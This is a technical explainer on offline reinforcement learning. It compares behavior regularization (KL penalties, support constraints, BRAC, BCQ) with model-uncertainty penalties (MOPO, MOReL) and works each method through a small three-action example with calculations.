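# Behavior regularization and model-uncertainty penalties in learning from logged data

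## Learning a policy from logged data and a learned model

Offline reinforcement learning is the problem of learning how to act from a fixed set of logged interactions, without collecting new ones. The logs might be a hospital's treatment records, a shop's transcripts of sales conversations, or a robotics laboratory's recordings of attempted grasps. In each case, the goal is to learn a better way of acting than the one recorded, but a half-trained program can't be allowed to practise on patients, customers or expensive hardware.

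A common approach is to fit a simulator to the logged data and train a policy in it. The policy then tends to drift towards situations where the simulator overestimates reward. Behavior regularization counters this by keeping the policy close to the behavior in the logged data. A model-uncertainty penalty reduces the reward where the simulator's predictions are uncertain. COMBO instead lowers the estimated value of simulated experience that the logged data does not cover. Developers of language-model agents face a related choice, because they start training from an existing model and often include a term that keeps the trained model close to it.

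### The offline setting

The terms used here are standard in reinforcement learning, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes as a loop between an agent and its environment. At each step, the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a. The environment then returns a numerical reward r and moves to a next state s′. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

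Most algorithms also learn a value function. Q(s,a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and follows π from then on, and it satisfies a recursion:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[Q(s′,a′)]

Here E denotes the average over the next state s′ and the action a′ that π chooses there. The recursion lets an algorithm learn Q from single recorded steps, without complete episodes. Its weakness is that the right-hand side includes the value of a′, an action of the policy being trained, and the log may contain no example of that action.

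*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline version as having the same aim, but the learner receives only a static dataset of steps (s, a, r, s′). The policy that produced the dataset is the behavior policy, π_b. It may be a mixture of sources, such as several doctors, an old controller and a test script, and often nobody has it in written form. The support of the log is the set of states and actions that have non-negligible probability in the data.

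To beat π_b, a learner must act differently from π_b, so it has to predict the results of actions that the log does not show. The guarantees of ordinary machine learning offer little protection here, because they apply to new cases from the same source as the training cases. Levine and colleagues illustrate the problem with an older result on imitation, an easier setting in which the log labels every state with the best action. Suppose a policy copies those labels with an error rate of ε on the logged states. Over an episode of H steps, the number of mistakes can grow as H²ε, because a single mistake can carry the agent into an unfamiliar state, where the error rate no longer holds and further mistakes follow. If the learner can visit new states and obtain labels there, the number grows only as Hε. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, these expressions give 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes.

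### The learned model

A learned model predicts the next state and reward and is fitted to the logged steps by ordinary supervised learning. To use it as a simulator, an algorithm starts from some state, uses the policy to choose an action and the model to predict the next state and reward, and repeats. The resulting sequence of steps is called a rollout. The algorithm can then improve the policy on rollouts much as it would on real experience, and generating them takes only computing time.

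A learned model is attractive because it does not depend on which policy gathered the data. According to *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this makes high returns possible even with data from a random policy, because the data still shows how the environment responds even though the policy never did anything useful for long. *MOPO* (2020), which introduced one of the best-known uncertainty penalties, explicitly aims to allow actions outside the support of the logged data. It is less clear whether models have an advantage in principle. Levine and colleagues point out that model-free methods also use the dataset as a kind of implicit model, and they leave the comparison as an open theoretical problem.

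### Model exploitation

Fitting a model minimizes its average error over the logged data. Many examples constrain its predictions where the data is dense, but where there are few or none, a neural network extrapolates, and its predictions can be much too high or much too low.

An optimizer then searches for the policy with the highest predicted return. It shifts probability towards actions whose return the model overestimates, especially those with the largest overestimates. It also drops actions whose return the model underestimates, but the only loss there is a missed opportunity. The errors therefore don't cancel, even if the model is right on average.

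Rollouts compound the model's errors because each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. A small error at one step moves the simulated agent slightly away from the logged states, where the model is less accurate, so the next error is likely to be bigger. In online learning, the agent would soon try the overrated action and receive a lower reward than predicted, and the refitted model would lower its prediction. Offline, as *MOPO* stresses, no further data arrive to correct the mistake.

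Model exploitation occurs when a policy gains predicted reward through the model's errors but loses real reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the idea to control theory in the 1990s and the term to work from 2018 and 2019. The same thing can happen with a learned value function, even without a model. According to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), a policy trained to maximize that function "learns to systematically exploit the largest errors in the value function". Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a standard online algorithm was trained on logged data from a simulated running task. The real return first rose and then fell sharply as training continued. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, which suggests a cause other than ordinary overfitting.

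A policy may not exploit the learned model's errors in every application. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each, and found only small differences. The paper attributes this to predicting only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. The comparison covers only one task, and the paper notes that its models of other environments may be less accurate. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) reports that optimizing under a model succeeds when the data cover a particularly broad range of states and actions. Levine and colleagues cite a model-based algorithm, designed for online use and built on short rollouts from logged states, that performed reasonably on offline tasks without modification. The risk of exploitation seems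 to depend on how far the policy can move from the data, in one step or over many.

Keeping the learned policy close to the logged data may rule out a better policy that lies outside the log. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still call this trade-off a fundamental challenge and criticize existing methods for achieving robustness through excessive pessimism.

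### An example with three actions

An invented example, small enough to work through by hand, has one state, three actions, and an episode that lasts one step. The discount therefore has no effect, and the value of an action is its reward.

| Action | Share of the log (π_b) | Predicted reward | True reward | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| a₂ | 0.099 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
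| a₃ | 0.001 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Given predicted rewards of 1, 2 and 4, an uncorrected optimizer puts all its probability on a₃. The predicted reward is 4, but the real reward is 0. Copying the log would have earned 0.90 × 1 + 0.099 × 2 + 0.001 × 0 = 1.098, or about 1.10, so optimization did worse than no optimization. The best available policy always takes a₂ and earns 2. The model ranks a₁ and a₂ correctly, but it ranks a₃ above a₂ when a₂ is actually better, and that error is enough to cause the failure. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formally defines this kind of inversion.

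The error would be hard to catch by testing the model on held-out records from the same source. Action a₃ appears about once in a thousand logged entries, so the model's average error over logged actions is 0.001 × 4 = 0.004. After the policy switches to a₃, the average error rises to 4, even though the model has not changed.

The last column shows ensemble disagreement, the usual substitute for knowing the error. It is the spread of predictions among several models fitted to the same data, for instance from different random starting points. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) defines one version for predicted states as the largest expected distance between the predictions of any two models in the ensemble. In the example, the models nearly agree on a₁ and a₂, where there are many records, and disagree widely on a₃. The disagreement of 3 understates the true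 error of 4, but it correctly singles out a₃. Real ensembles may not reveal an error this way, because models that share data and design can also share a mistake.

### Where a correction can enter

An algorithm can intervene at three places in this procedure: the policy, the simulated reward, and the value function. It can forbid or penalize departures from π_b, so that a₃ stays rare because it was rare in the log. It can reduce the simulated reward by an amount that grows with the model's estimated error before the optimizer uses that reward. Or it can leave the predicted rewards unchanged and add a term to the training of Q that lowers its estimates for actions or simulated states outside the log.

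The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Levine and colleagues show that a penalty on distance from π_b can be subtracted from the reward, which makes the agent avoid both unusual actions and actions that lead to unusual behavior later. This is still behavior regularization, because it measures distance from the logged behavior and does not estimate the model's error. Other methods alter the model's predicted transitions. MOReL, for example, moves the simulated agent into a terminal state with a poor reward when disagreement passes a threshold, which works much like a very large reward penalty that applies only above that threshold.

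### Measuring the distance between policies

Keeping a policy "close" to π_b requires a measure of distance, and two recur throughout this literature. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average of the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, with the average taken over the actions of the new policy:

D_KL(π ‖ π_b) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / π_b(a)]

The sum runs over the actions available in a state. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical. It has no upper limit and becomes infinite if π takes an action to which π_b gives probability zero. It is not symmetric, so the order of the two policies matters.

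Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

D_TV(π, π_b) = ½ Σ |π(a) − π_b(a)|

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any set of actions, and it lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the distance for a policy that always takes a₂ is ½ × (0.90 + 0.901 + 0.001) = 0.901. The KL divergence of the same policy is log(1/0.099), or 2.31 with natural logarithms.

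| Policy | KL divergence from π_b | Total variation distance from π_b |
|---|---|---|
| Always a₁ | 0.11 | 0.100 |
| Always a₂ | 2.31 | 0.901 |
| Always a₃ | 6.91 | 0.999 |

Total variation is nearly the same for the good departure and the disastrous one, because both put almost all their probability on actions that π_b rarely takes. KL divergence differs much more between them, since it depends on how rare the chosen action was under π_b. But neither quantity depends on reward or on the model's accuracy, so both columns would be the same if a₃ had really been worth 4.

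The same formulas apply to predictions of the next state, and there total variation connects distance with lost return. Let ε_m bound the model's average error in total variation, let ε_π bound the distance between π and π_b, and let r_max be the largest possible reward. Levine and colleagues give a bound, from earlier work on short rollouts, under which the real return falls short of the predicted return by at most

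2γ·r_max·(ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4·r_max·ε_π / (1 − γ)

If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10. With a model error of 0.01, the return of a policy identical to π_b can fall at most 1.8 below the model's prediction. At a distance of only 0.05 from π_b, the bound allows a shortfall of 21.8, which is more than the whole range of returns, so it guarantees nothing. The bound describes the worst case, and actual shortfalls may be far smaller. The first term includes ε_π alongside the model error because a policy that departs from the logged behavior reaches states where the model is less reliable, and dividing by (1 − γ)² makes the effect much larger over long horizons.

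## Keeping the policy close to the logged behavior

Behavior regularization acts on the policy and leaves the model's predictions as they are. The most common version subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the expected value, so that in each state the objective to maximize is

E[Q(s,a)] − τ · D_KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_b(·|s))

where the average runs over the actions that π chooses. The weight τ sets the price of departing from the log. At τ = 0 the optimizer goes wherever Q is highest, and as τ grows the best policy approaches π_b.

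### Solving the KL-penalized problem

The problem has an exact solution. For a single state, attach a multiplier μ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and differentiate with respect to π(a). The derivative is

Q(a) − τ · log[π(a) / π_b(a)] − τ − μ

which is zero when π(a) is proportional to π_b(a) · exp(Q(a)/τ). Dividing by Z(s), the sum of these products over all actions, turns them into probabilities:

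π(a|s) = π_b(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Z(s)

The KL divergence is convex in π, so this point is the maximum. Villaflor, Dolan and Schneider (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Offline Reinforcement Learning with Model-Based Policy Optimization*, derive the same formula by imposing a hard limit on the divergence, with τ as the multiplier on that limit. The formula weights each action by its logged frequency times an exponential factor, which is larger for actions with higher predicted value. An action that never occurs in the log keeps probability zero, however high its predicted value.

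In the three-action example, the logged frequencies are 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001, and the predicted rewards are 1, 2 and 4. At τ = 1, the weights are 0.90·e = 2.446, 0.099·e² = 0.732 and 0.001·e⁴ = 0.055. Dividing the weights by their sum gives probabilities of 0.757, 0.226 and 0.017. Since the true reward of a₃ is zero, the policy's expected reward is 0.757 × 1 + 0.226 × 2 = 1.21.

| τ | π(a₁) | π(a₂) | π(a₃) | Predicted reward | True reward | KL divergence from π_b |
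|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.757 | 0.226 | 0.017 | 1.28 | 1.21 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.649 | 0.298 | 0.052 | 1.46 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.442 | 0.359 | 0.198 | 1.95 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.963 | 3.92 | 0.07 | 6.55 |

No value of τ gives a policy with an actual reward above about 1.25, although a₂ has a reward of 2. Lowering τ moves probability from a₁ to a₂, but it raises the probability of a₃ faster. The penalty is 6.91τ for a policy that always takes a₃ and 2.31τ for one that always takes a₂, a difference of 4.60τ. The model's predicted reward is 2 higher for a₃ than for a₂, so a₃ becomes more likely than a₂ once τ drops below about 0.43. The predicted reward doesn't reveal this problem, because it keeps rising down the table.

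Another difficulty in choosing τ is that halving it can have very different effects depending on its starting value. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 raises the divergence from 0.10 to 1.20, and halving it again raises the divergence to 6.55. In *BRAC+*, Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021) therefore set a ceiling on the divergence and let the algorithm adjust the weight. In *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) compared fixed and adjustable weights using a different distance measure and found a modest but consistent advantage for fixed weights. With the recommended ceiling, the adjustable weight kept growing during training, which suggests that the policy almost never satisfied the constraint.

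### Dependence on the reference

When Q is correct, the formula never does worse than the policy that supplies its starting weights. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an update using the exact values of the reference policy does at least as well as that policy in every state and adds no new actions. In the example, Q is incorrect, and at τ = 0.25 the policy earns 0.07, while copying the log would have earned 1.10.

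A poor reference still limits how much the policy can gain. Hu and colleagues sorted logged trajectories by return and trained one imitation policy on each of the best, middle and worst 5%. They used each as the reference for the same learning algorithm on four simulated locomotion datasets. The best reference led to a better trained policy than the worst on all four datasets, and each trained policy roughly matched or beat its reference.

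Hu and colleagues' remedy is to make the newly trained policy the next reference and repeat. In a one-step problem, this multiplies the exponential weights together, so four rounds at τ = 1 give the same policy as one round at τ = 0.25. In the example, that policy would earn 1.86 if it were trained with the correct rewards, but it earns 0.07 with the model's predictions. Hu and colleagues prove that repetition converges to the best policy within the log's support when the sets of states and actions are finite and evaluation is accurate at each round. Their practical version also penalizes departures from the original π_b, because errors otherwise build up from round to round.

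### Support constraints

A support constraint restricts a policy to actions that are frequent enough in the log. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) define it so that the policy gives zero probability to any action whose logged frequency is below a threshold but can divide its probability among the remaining actions in any way.

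In the example, a minimum frequency of 1% allows a₁ and a₂. The optimizer picks a₂ every time, for a reward of 2. A minimum of 10% excludes a₂, whose frequency is 9.9%, and gives a reward of 1, slightly less than copying the log would give. A minimum of 0.05% also allows a₃ and gives a reward of 0. The 1% constraint gives a higher reward than every KL penalty in the table because it doesn't penalize the policy for abandoning a₁.

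Kumar and colleagues make the same argument with a behavior policy that chooses actions almost uniformly at random. Its log may cover every action well, so a learner could safely commit to the best one, but a KL penalty still discourages this. With ten equally frequent actions, the penalty for always choosing one of them is 2.3τ, no matter how much data supports the choice.

The example favors the threshold because its rare action is also the one the model gets wrong. If a₃ had really been worth 4, the 1% threshold would have given up half the available reward, and the KL policy at τ = 0.25 would have earned 3.92. Kumar and colleagues describe this trade-off with a two-part bound. The first part grows as the permitted policies move away from the data, and the second grows as the restriction excludes better policies. Lowering the threshold increases the first part and reduces the second.

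Continuous actions make exact frequencies unavailable. Kumar and colleagues' algorithm, BEAR, instead compares samples from the two policies using maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] − 2·E[k(x,y)] + E[k(y,y′)]

Here x and x′ are actions from π, y and y′ are actions from π_b, and the kernel k measures how similar two actions are. MMD is small when samples from the two policies are similar. It does not directly test whether an action passes a frequency threshold. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the justification for treating MMD as a support constraint is mostly empirical, and reports numerical instability on some narrow datasets.

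BCQ, introduced in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018), instead restricts actions by training a generative model to propose ones like those in the log. It allows small adjustments to these proposals and chooses the one with the highest Q. Part of the motivation came from an experiment in which two agents learned from the same data with the same algorithm, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other agent did much worse in every trial. Its policy favored actions that the data did not cover, so nothing corrected its estimates of their value.

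The number of proposals controls how far BCQ can depart from the log. In the three-action example, ignoring the adjustments, ten proposals include a₃ about 1% of the time, and choosing the one with the highest estimated value gives an average reward of 1.63. With a hundred proposals, the average is 1.81. A thousand include a₃ more often than not, and the average falls to 0.74. Wu and colleagues tested BCQ on four harder problems, all locomotion tasks, and found it clearly worse than a KL penalty on every one, though they noted that more tuning might have helped.

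### A log with two peaks

The differences between these measures are clearest when the log mixes two ways of acting. Zhang and colleagues construct a behavior policy over a single continuous action. It draws 30% of its actions from a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 0.3, and 70% from one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The learned policy is a normal distribution with standard deviation fixed at 0.2, so training changes only its mean.

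The order of the policies in the KL divergence matters a great deal. The following values come from applying the definition to Zhang and colleagues' distributions.

| Center of π | Density of π_b there | D_KL(π ‖ π_b) | D_KL(π_b ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.40 | 1.33 | 141 |
| 0 | 0.0002 | 8.85 | 51 |
| 0.8 | 0.031 | 3.73 | 43 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 61 |

D_KL(π ‖ π_b) averages over the learned policy's actions, so it penalizes actions that are rare in the log and is lowest when the policy is near the larger peak. D_KL(π_b ‖ π) averages over logged actions and penalizes the policy for failing to cover them. A single narrow distribution cannot cover both peaks, so this second penalty is lowest when the distribution is centered at the overall average, 0.8, where there are few logged actions. It would also be infinite for a policy that always takes a₂ in the three-action example, because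 that policy never takes a₁.

Zhang and colleagues report that MMD is lowest for a policy centered near zero, in the gap between the peaks, but the location of the minimum depends on the kernel. With a very wide Gaussian kernel, MMD compares little more than the two averages, so the minimum is near 0.8. With the Laplacian kernel they name and the weights and widths they print, direct calculation gives a minimum close to the larger peak. MMD can fail on logs with several peaks, but this example is weaker evidence of that than they suggest.

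D_KL(π ‖ π_b) can also fail if the estimate of π_b is poor. Many algorithms first train an imitation policy on the log and measure divergence from that policy. If the imitation policy is a single normal distribution, the best fit to Zhang and colleagues' data has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1.89. This fit gives the empty region around 0 a higher density than the peak at 2, so the penalty steers the policy towards actions that almost never occur in the log.

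### Diffusion policies and the KL along a path

A more expressive policy can represent both peaks. Diffusion policies generate an action by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each of N steps. They can produce several separate clusters of actions, but the usual KL penalty requires the probability of the final action, which is difficult to compute.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measure the divergence along the whole path from noise to action. They first train a diffusion policy to imitate the log. The learned policy starts from the same noise distribution, so the starting point adds nothing, and the path divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at the N steps. Each step is a normal distribution with a known variance, so its divergence is the squared distance between the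 two policies' predicted means, divided by twice the variance.

Gao and colleagues prove that the path penalty has the same optimal action distribution as the ordinary KL penalty. The path divergence equals the divergence between the final action distributions plus a nonnegative term for differences in how the policies reach each action. The learned policy can make this term zero by reaching every action the way the imitation policy does, so the term is zero at the optimum. To avoid differentiating through the full path, the algorithm also learns values for partly denoised actions and trains each step separately. In the paper's tests, the algorithm outperformed the other offline methods on standard control datasets.

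The path penalty solves a problem of representation and calculation but doesn't correct the errors in Q. It has the same optimum as the KL penalty, so applying it to the three-action problem would give the rewards already in the KL table.

### Penalties without an estimate of the behavior policy

AWR (advantage-weighted regression) and AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic) impose a KL penalty implicitly. They train the policy to imitate logged actions, weighting each one by exp(A(s,a)/τ), where the advantage A is Q minus the current policy's average value in that state. Subtracting the same number from every action's value does not change the solution, and logged actions already occur with the frequencies of π_b, so weighted imitation approximates the exact formula without an estimate of π_b.

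According to Villaflor and colleagues, this is especially useful when the log is small, mixes several sources, or comes from a person whose behavior the policy network cannot represent. The shape of the network's output distribution still matters. The target distribution comes from penalizing D_KL(π ‖ π_b), but weighted imitation fits the network to it by minimizing the divergence in the opposite order, which favors covering every peak. A network whose output distribution has a single peak can therefore still settle in the gap between the target's peaks. Villaflor and colleagues use a mixture of five normal distributions.

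They also cap the weights at 20, which can temporarily change the result. In the three-action example with τ = 0.25 and exact fitting, the first capped update earns 1.75 because a₃ is too rare for a weight of 20 to make it common. Later updates measure advantages against the improved policy, so the weights of a₁ and a₂ shrink while a₃'s weight stays at the cap. By the seventh update, the policy again earns 0.07.

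### Penalizing the value target or the policy update

In an algorithm that learns Q and a policy together, the divergence penalty can appear in the policy update alone or also in the target for Q. Wu and colleagues built a framework called BRAC to compare these choices. When the penalty is part of the value target, the target is

r + γ · [Q(s′,a′) − τ · D(π(·|s′), π_b(·|s′))]

where D is the chosen distance. Suppose an action leads to a state where the policy departs from the log by a divergence of 2. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, the target drops by 1.8, so the policy learns to avoid the action that leads there. A penalty in the policy update alone discourages departures in the current state but leaves their future cost out of Q.

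Wu and colleagues tested the options on four simulated locomotion tasks, each with five datasets of a million steps collected by partly trained policies with different kinds of added noise. Including the penalty in the value target worked slightly better in most cases but was slightly more sensitive to tuning. None of the four distance measures was consistently best, and measures designed specifically to match support had no clear benefit.

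These results do not support Kumar and colleagues' preference for support matching on such tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the noise in their data varied the states more than the actions available at any one state. They expect the distinction to matter more in small state spaces and one-step problems, and the three-action example is one such problem.

The comparison also relied on information that an offline learner would lack, because Wu and colleagues chose the learning rate and penalty strength by testing policies in the real simulator. They tried using the learned Q-values to predict which policies would perform well, but the predictions were poor. They also found that reusing settings tuned for MMD could make KL look worse than it was.

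A penalty that changes only the policy can also be outweighed if Q overestimates an action outside the log by enough. Training on the log does not directly correct Q for such actions, as Kostrikov, Tompson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization*. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how Q generalizes, its values can keep rising even while the policy satisfies a KL limit. Both groups therefore penalize steep changes in value as the action changes. Kostrikov and colleagues write Q as the logarithm of the estimated behavior policy plus a learned correction, and apply this penalty to the correction.

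### Adding the constraint to model-based training

The same penalties can guide a policy inside a learned model. *Behavioral Priors and Dynamics Models* (2021) introduces an algorithm called MABE that works as follows:

1. Fit a model of the next state and reward to the log. Fit an imitation policy p(a|s) as well, giving more weight to logged actions with high estimated value.
2. Start from a random logged state and run the current policy in the learned model for a fixed number of steps. Add this rollout to a pool that already contains the log.
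3. Draw steps from the pool and train Q towards r + γ · [Q(s′,a′) − τ · D_KL(π(·|s′) ‖ p(·|s′))].
4. Update π to increase Q(s,a) − τ · D_KL(π(·|s) ‖ p(·|s)).
5. Raise τ if the divergence is above its target, lower it if the divergence is below, and repeat from step 2.

A separate formula in the paper adds log p to log π inside the penalty, where the KL divergence requires subtraction. As written, it would reward actions for being rare in the log and put 99.9% of the probability on a₃ at τ = 1. The KL divergence in the algorithm matches the paper's verbal description. Two of the printed update lines also appear to have reversed signs, which steps 4 and 5 above correct.

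Because p favors high-value actions, MABE keeps the policy close to an improved version of the logged behavior. MABE can also include an estimate of the model's uncertainty, but it does not need one, and the paper reports only marginal gains from adding it.

Rollouts can also reach unfamiliar states. Without a model, the algorithm updates Q only at logged states, so unfamiliar actions are the main concern. At an unfamiliar state, the imitation policy has to extrapolate as well, and its probabilities may no longer indicate which actions the log supports.

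Villaflor and colleagues' algorithm, MB2PO, combines rollouts with AWAC's implicit penalty and also penalizes model uncertainty. Weighted imitation keeps the policy close to whatever data it imitates. Because MB2PO mixes logged steps with recent rollouts, the policy stays close partly to π_b and partly to its own recent versions. The proportion of logged data therefore also controls how conservative the policy is.

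### What the return bound guarantees

Villaflor and colleagues explain why a policy constraint should help in a learned model by quoting the worst-case bound given earlier, from Janner and colleagues' work on short rollouts. In the earlier calculation, with γ = 0.9 and a maximum return of 10, the bound allowed a shortfall of 21.8, of which 20 came from the policy's distance of 0.05 from π_b.

Each 0.01 of policy distance adds 4 to the shortfall, so the distance must be below about 0.02 for the shortfall to be under 10. A KL constraint can enforce this limit because, by Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(D_KL/2). The KL would have to be below roughly 0.00084, but even the cautious τ = 1 policy in the three-action example has a KL of 0.10. The bound therefore supports staying close to the logged behavior but helps little in choosing τ.

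### Small departures over many steps

Constraining a policy's actions does not directly constrain the states they lead to. Suppose a policy that has stayed with the logged behavior so far has at most a 2% chance of departing from it at the next step. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one departure can reach 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Some departures will be harmless, but any of them may lead to states where the model and the imitation policy have little data. Short rollouts limit this drift during training, but the deployed policy has to act for the whole episode.

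A support constraint has a similar weakness. In a task where each sequence of actions leads to a different state, the learned policy might always pick an action that the log contains 9.9% of the time. Every choice passes a 1% threshold, but after three steps the policy is in a state that the behavior policy reaches with probability 0.099³, or about one in a thousand, which is as rare as a₃ was in the one-step example.

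Kumar and colleagues' analysis includes this effect. Their bound on how far the permitted policies can drift from the data depends on the rarest state those policies can reach. If π_b visits that state with frequency 0.001, then with γ = 0.9 and a 1% threshold, the bound is about 8,900 times its value for the behavior policy. Fujimoto and colleagues try to counter the drift by also favoring actions that lead to familiar states. Their method, BCQ, trains two Q-functions and gives more weight to the lower estimate, on the assumption that the Q-functions disagree most where data is scarce.

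## Penalizing what the model is uncertain about

A policy constraint discourages every departure from the log, even to states and actions where the learned model is accurate. An uncertainty penalty instead subtracts λu(s,a) from each predicted reward, where u estimates the model's error at state s and action a. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the reduced rewards. *MOPO* derives this rule from a lower bound on the real return. The bound requires u to be at least as large as the true error everywhere, which is hard to ensure in practice.

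### From model errors to lost return

Let J(π) be a policy's real expected return and Ĵ(π) its return in the learned model. To compare them, suppose the policy runs in the model for the first j steps and in the real environment from then on. At j = 0 the whole run is real, and as j grows without limit the whole run becomes simulated. Moving from j to j + 1 replaces one real transition with a simulated one, so the total gap is a sum of one-step changes:

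Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ · Σₜ γᵗ · E[G(sₜ,aₜ)]

The average is over the states and actions that the policy encounters in the model. G(s,a) is the expected real value of the model's next state minus the expected real value of the true next state. G(s,a) is therefore zero for a wrong prediction if the predicted and true states have the same real value. The formula assumes a known reward function, but the argument extends to a learned one if the reward is treated as part of the next state.

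An offline learner cannot calculate G, because G depends on the policy's real value function. It can be bounded, though. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, every state is worth between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ), so

|G(s,a)| ≤ r_max/(1 − γ) · D_TV(T̂(s,a), T(s,a))

where T̂ and T are the model's and the environment's distributions over the next state. (*MOPO* prints the same constant for rewards between −r_max and r_max, where it should be twice as large.) A second version assumes that value changes smoothly with the state and measures how far apart the predicted and true states are. It treats a near miss as a small error, but the smoothness assumption is generally impossible to check.

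The next premise is that u(s,a) is at least as large as the total variation distance at every state and action. With λ = γ·r_max/(1 − γ), the deduction λu then covers the largest possible loss from each transition, and

J(π) ≥ Σₜ γᵗ · E[r(sₜ,aₜ) − λu(sₜ,aₜ)]

The right-hand side is the penalized return, which the algorithm optimizes, so a policy's return in the penalized model can't exceed its true return.

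For γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, λ is 9. If u is 0.01 at every step, the deductions add up to 9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.9. At this model error, the earlier bound based on policy distance allowed twice that shortfall even for an unchanged behavior policy. The new bound has no term for distance from π_b, but it requires u to be at least as large as the model error wherever the policy goes in the model. The earlier bound required only an average error over logged data.

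### What the theorem guarantees

Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalized return, and let ε_u(π) = Σₜ γᵗ · E[u(sₜ,aₜ)] be the error estimate that a policy accumulates along its path in the model. Theorem 4.4 of *MOPO* states that

J(π̂) ≥ max over π of [J(π) − 2λ·ε_u(π)]

The learned policy's real return is at least any other policy's return minus twice that policy's accumulated penalty. The penalty is doubled because the model may underestimate the other policy's return by up to λε_u(π), and the penalty then subtracts another λε_u(π). In the numerical case above, a policy with u = 0.01 throughout can have a real return at most 1.8 higher than that of π̂.

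The other policy can be π_b itself. The model should be fairly accurate along the path of π_b, so π̂ should be at worst slightly worse than the logged behavior. The other policy can also be far outside the log, and the guarantee is still useful if the model remains accurate there. A higher limit on accumulated error brings better policies into the comparison but increases the deduction. The algorithm doesn't have to set this limit, because the inequality holds for every policy at once.

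### The penalty in the three-action example

At λ = 1, the penalized rewards are 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 for a₁, 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 for a₂ and 4 − 3 = 1 for a₃. The optimizer chooses a₂ and earns 2, the highest reward available.

It does so even though the theorem's premise fails. The model overestimates a₃ by 4 and the penalty removes only 3, so the penalized reward of 1 is still above the true reward of 0. Raising λ to 4/3 makes the penalty at least as large as every error, and the theorem then guarantees a reward of at least 2 − 2 × (4/3) × 0.1 = 1.73.

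Selecting the best action requires weaker conditions than the theorem does. Any λ between about 0.69 and 20 selects a₂. Below that range, a₃ still has the highest score, and the policy earns 0. Above it, the penalty for the small disagreement on a₂ outweighs its advantage over a₁, so the policy selects a₁ and earns 1. The range is wide because ensemble disagreement is 30 times as large for a₃ as for a₂. It would shrink or vanish if the models made similar wrong predictions for a₃.

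### Ending the rollout

MOPO deducts more reward as the model's uncertainty grows, whereas MOReL sends the agent to a bad terminal state once uncertainty passes a threshold. In theory, the threshold applies to the distance between the learned and true dynamics. That distance is unknown, so the practical version, as *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes it, uses the largest difference between any two ensemble members' predictions.

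In the three-action example, a threshold of 1 sends a₃ to the terminal state and leaves the predicted rewards of a₁ and a₂ unchanged, so the policy again earns 2. A threshold of 0.07 would also exclude a₂ and reduce the reward to 1. A threshold above 3 would not exclude a₃.

The two methods differ more over several steps. Suppose a route includes one step with a disagreement of 3 and then leads to a reward of 10 in well-recorded states. With λ = 1 and no discounting, MOPO deducts 3 and the route is still worth taking. MOReL with a threshold of 1 ends the rollout at the uncertain step. *MOPO* presents the graded penalty as a potential advantage because it lets the policy take a few risky actions and then return to well-recorded states. But if the model is wrong about the risky step, the real agent may never reach those states, and ending the rollout would have been safer.

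### Missing data and random outcomes

A model can be unsure of an outcome because it has seen few examples or because the outcome is random. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) uses the standard terms, epistemic uncertainty for the model's own inaccuracy and aleatory (or aleatoric) uncertainty for randomness in the environment. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

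Suppose an action pays 0 or 2 with equal probability and appears 10,000 times in the log. Well-fitted models will all predict an average and a standard deviation of about 1, and their averages will differ by only about 0.01. Their predicted distributions are almost exactly right, so the theorem would allow a u close to zero.

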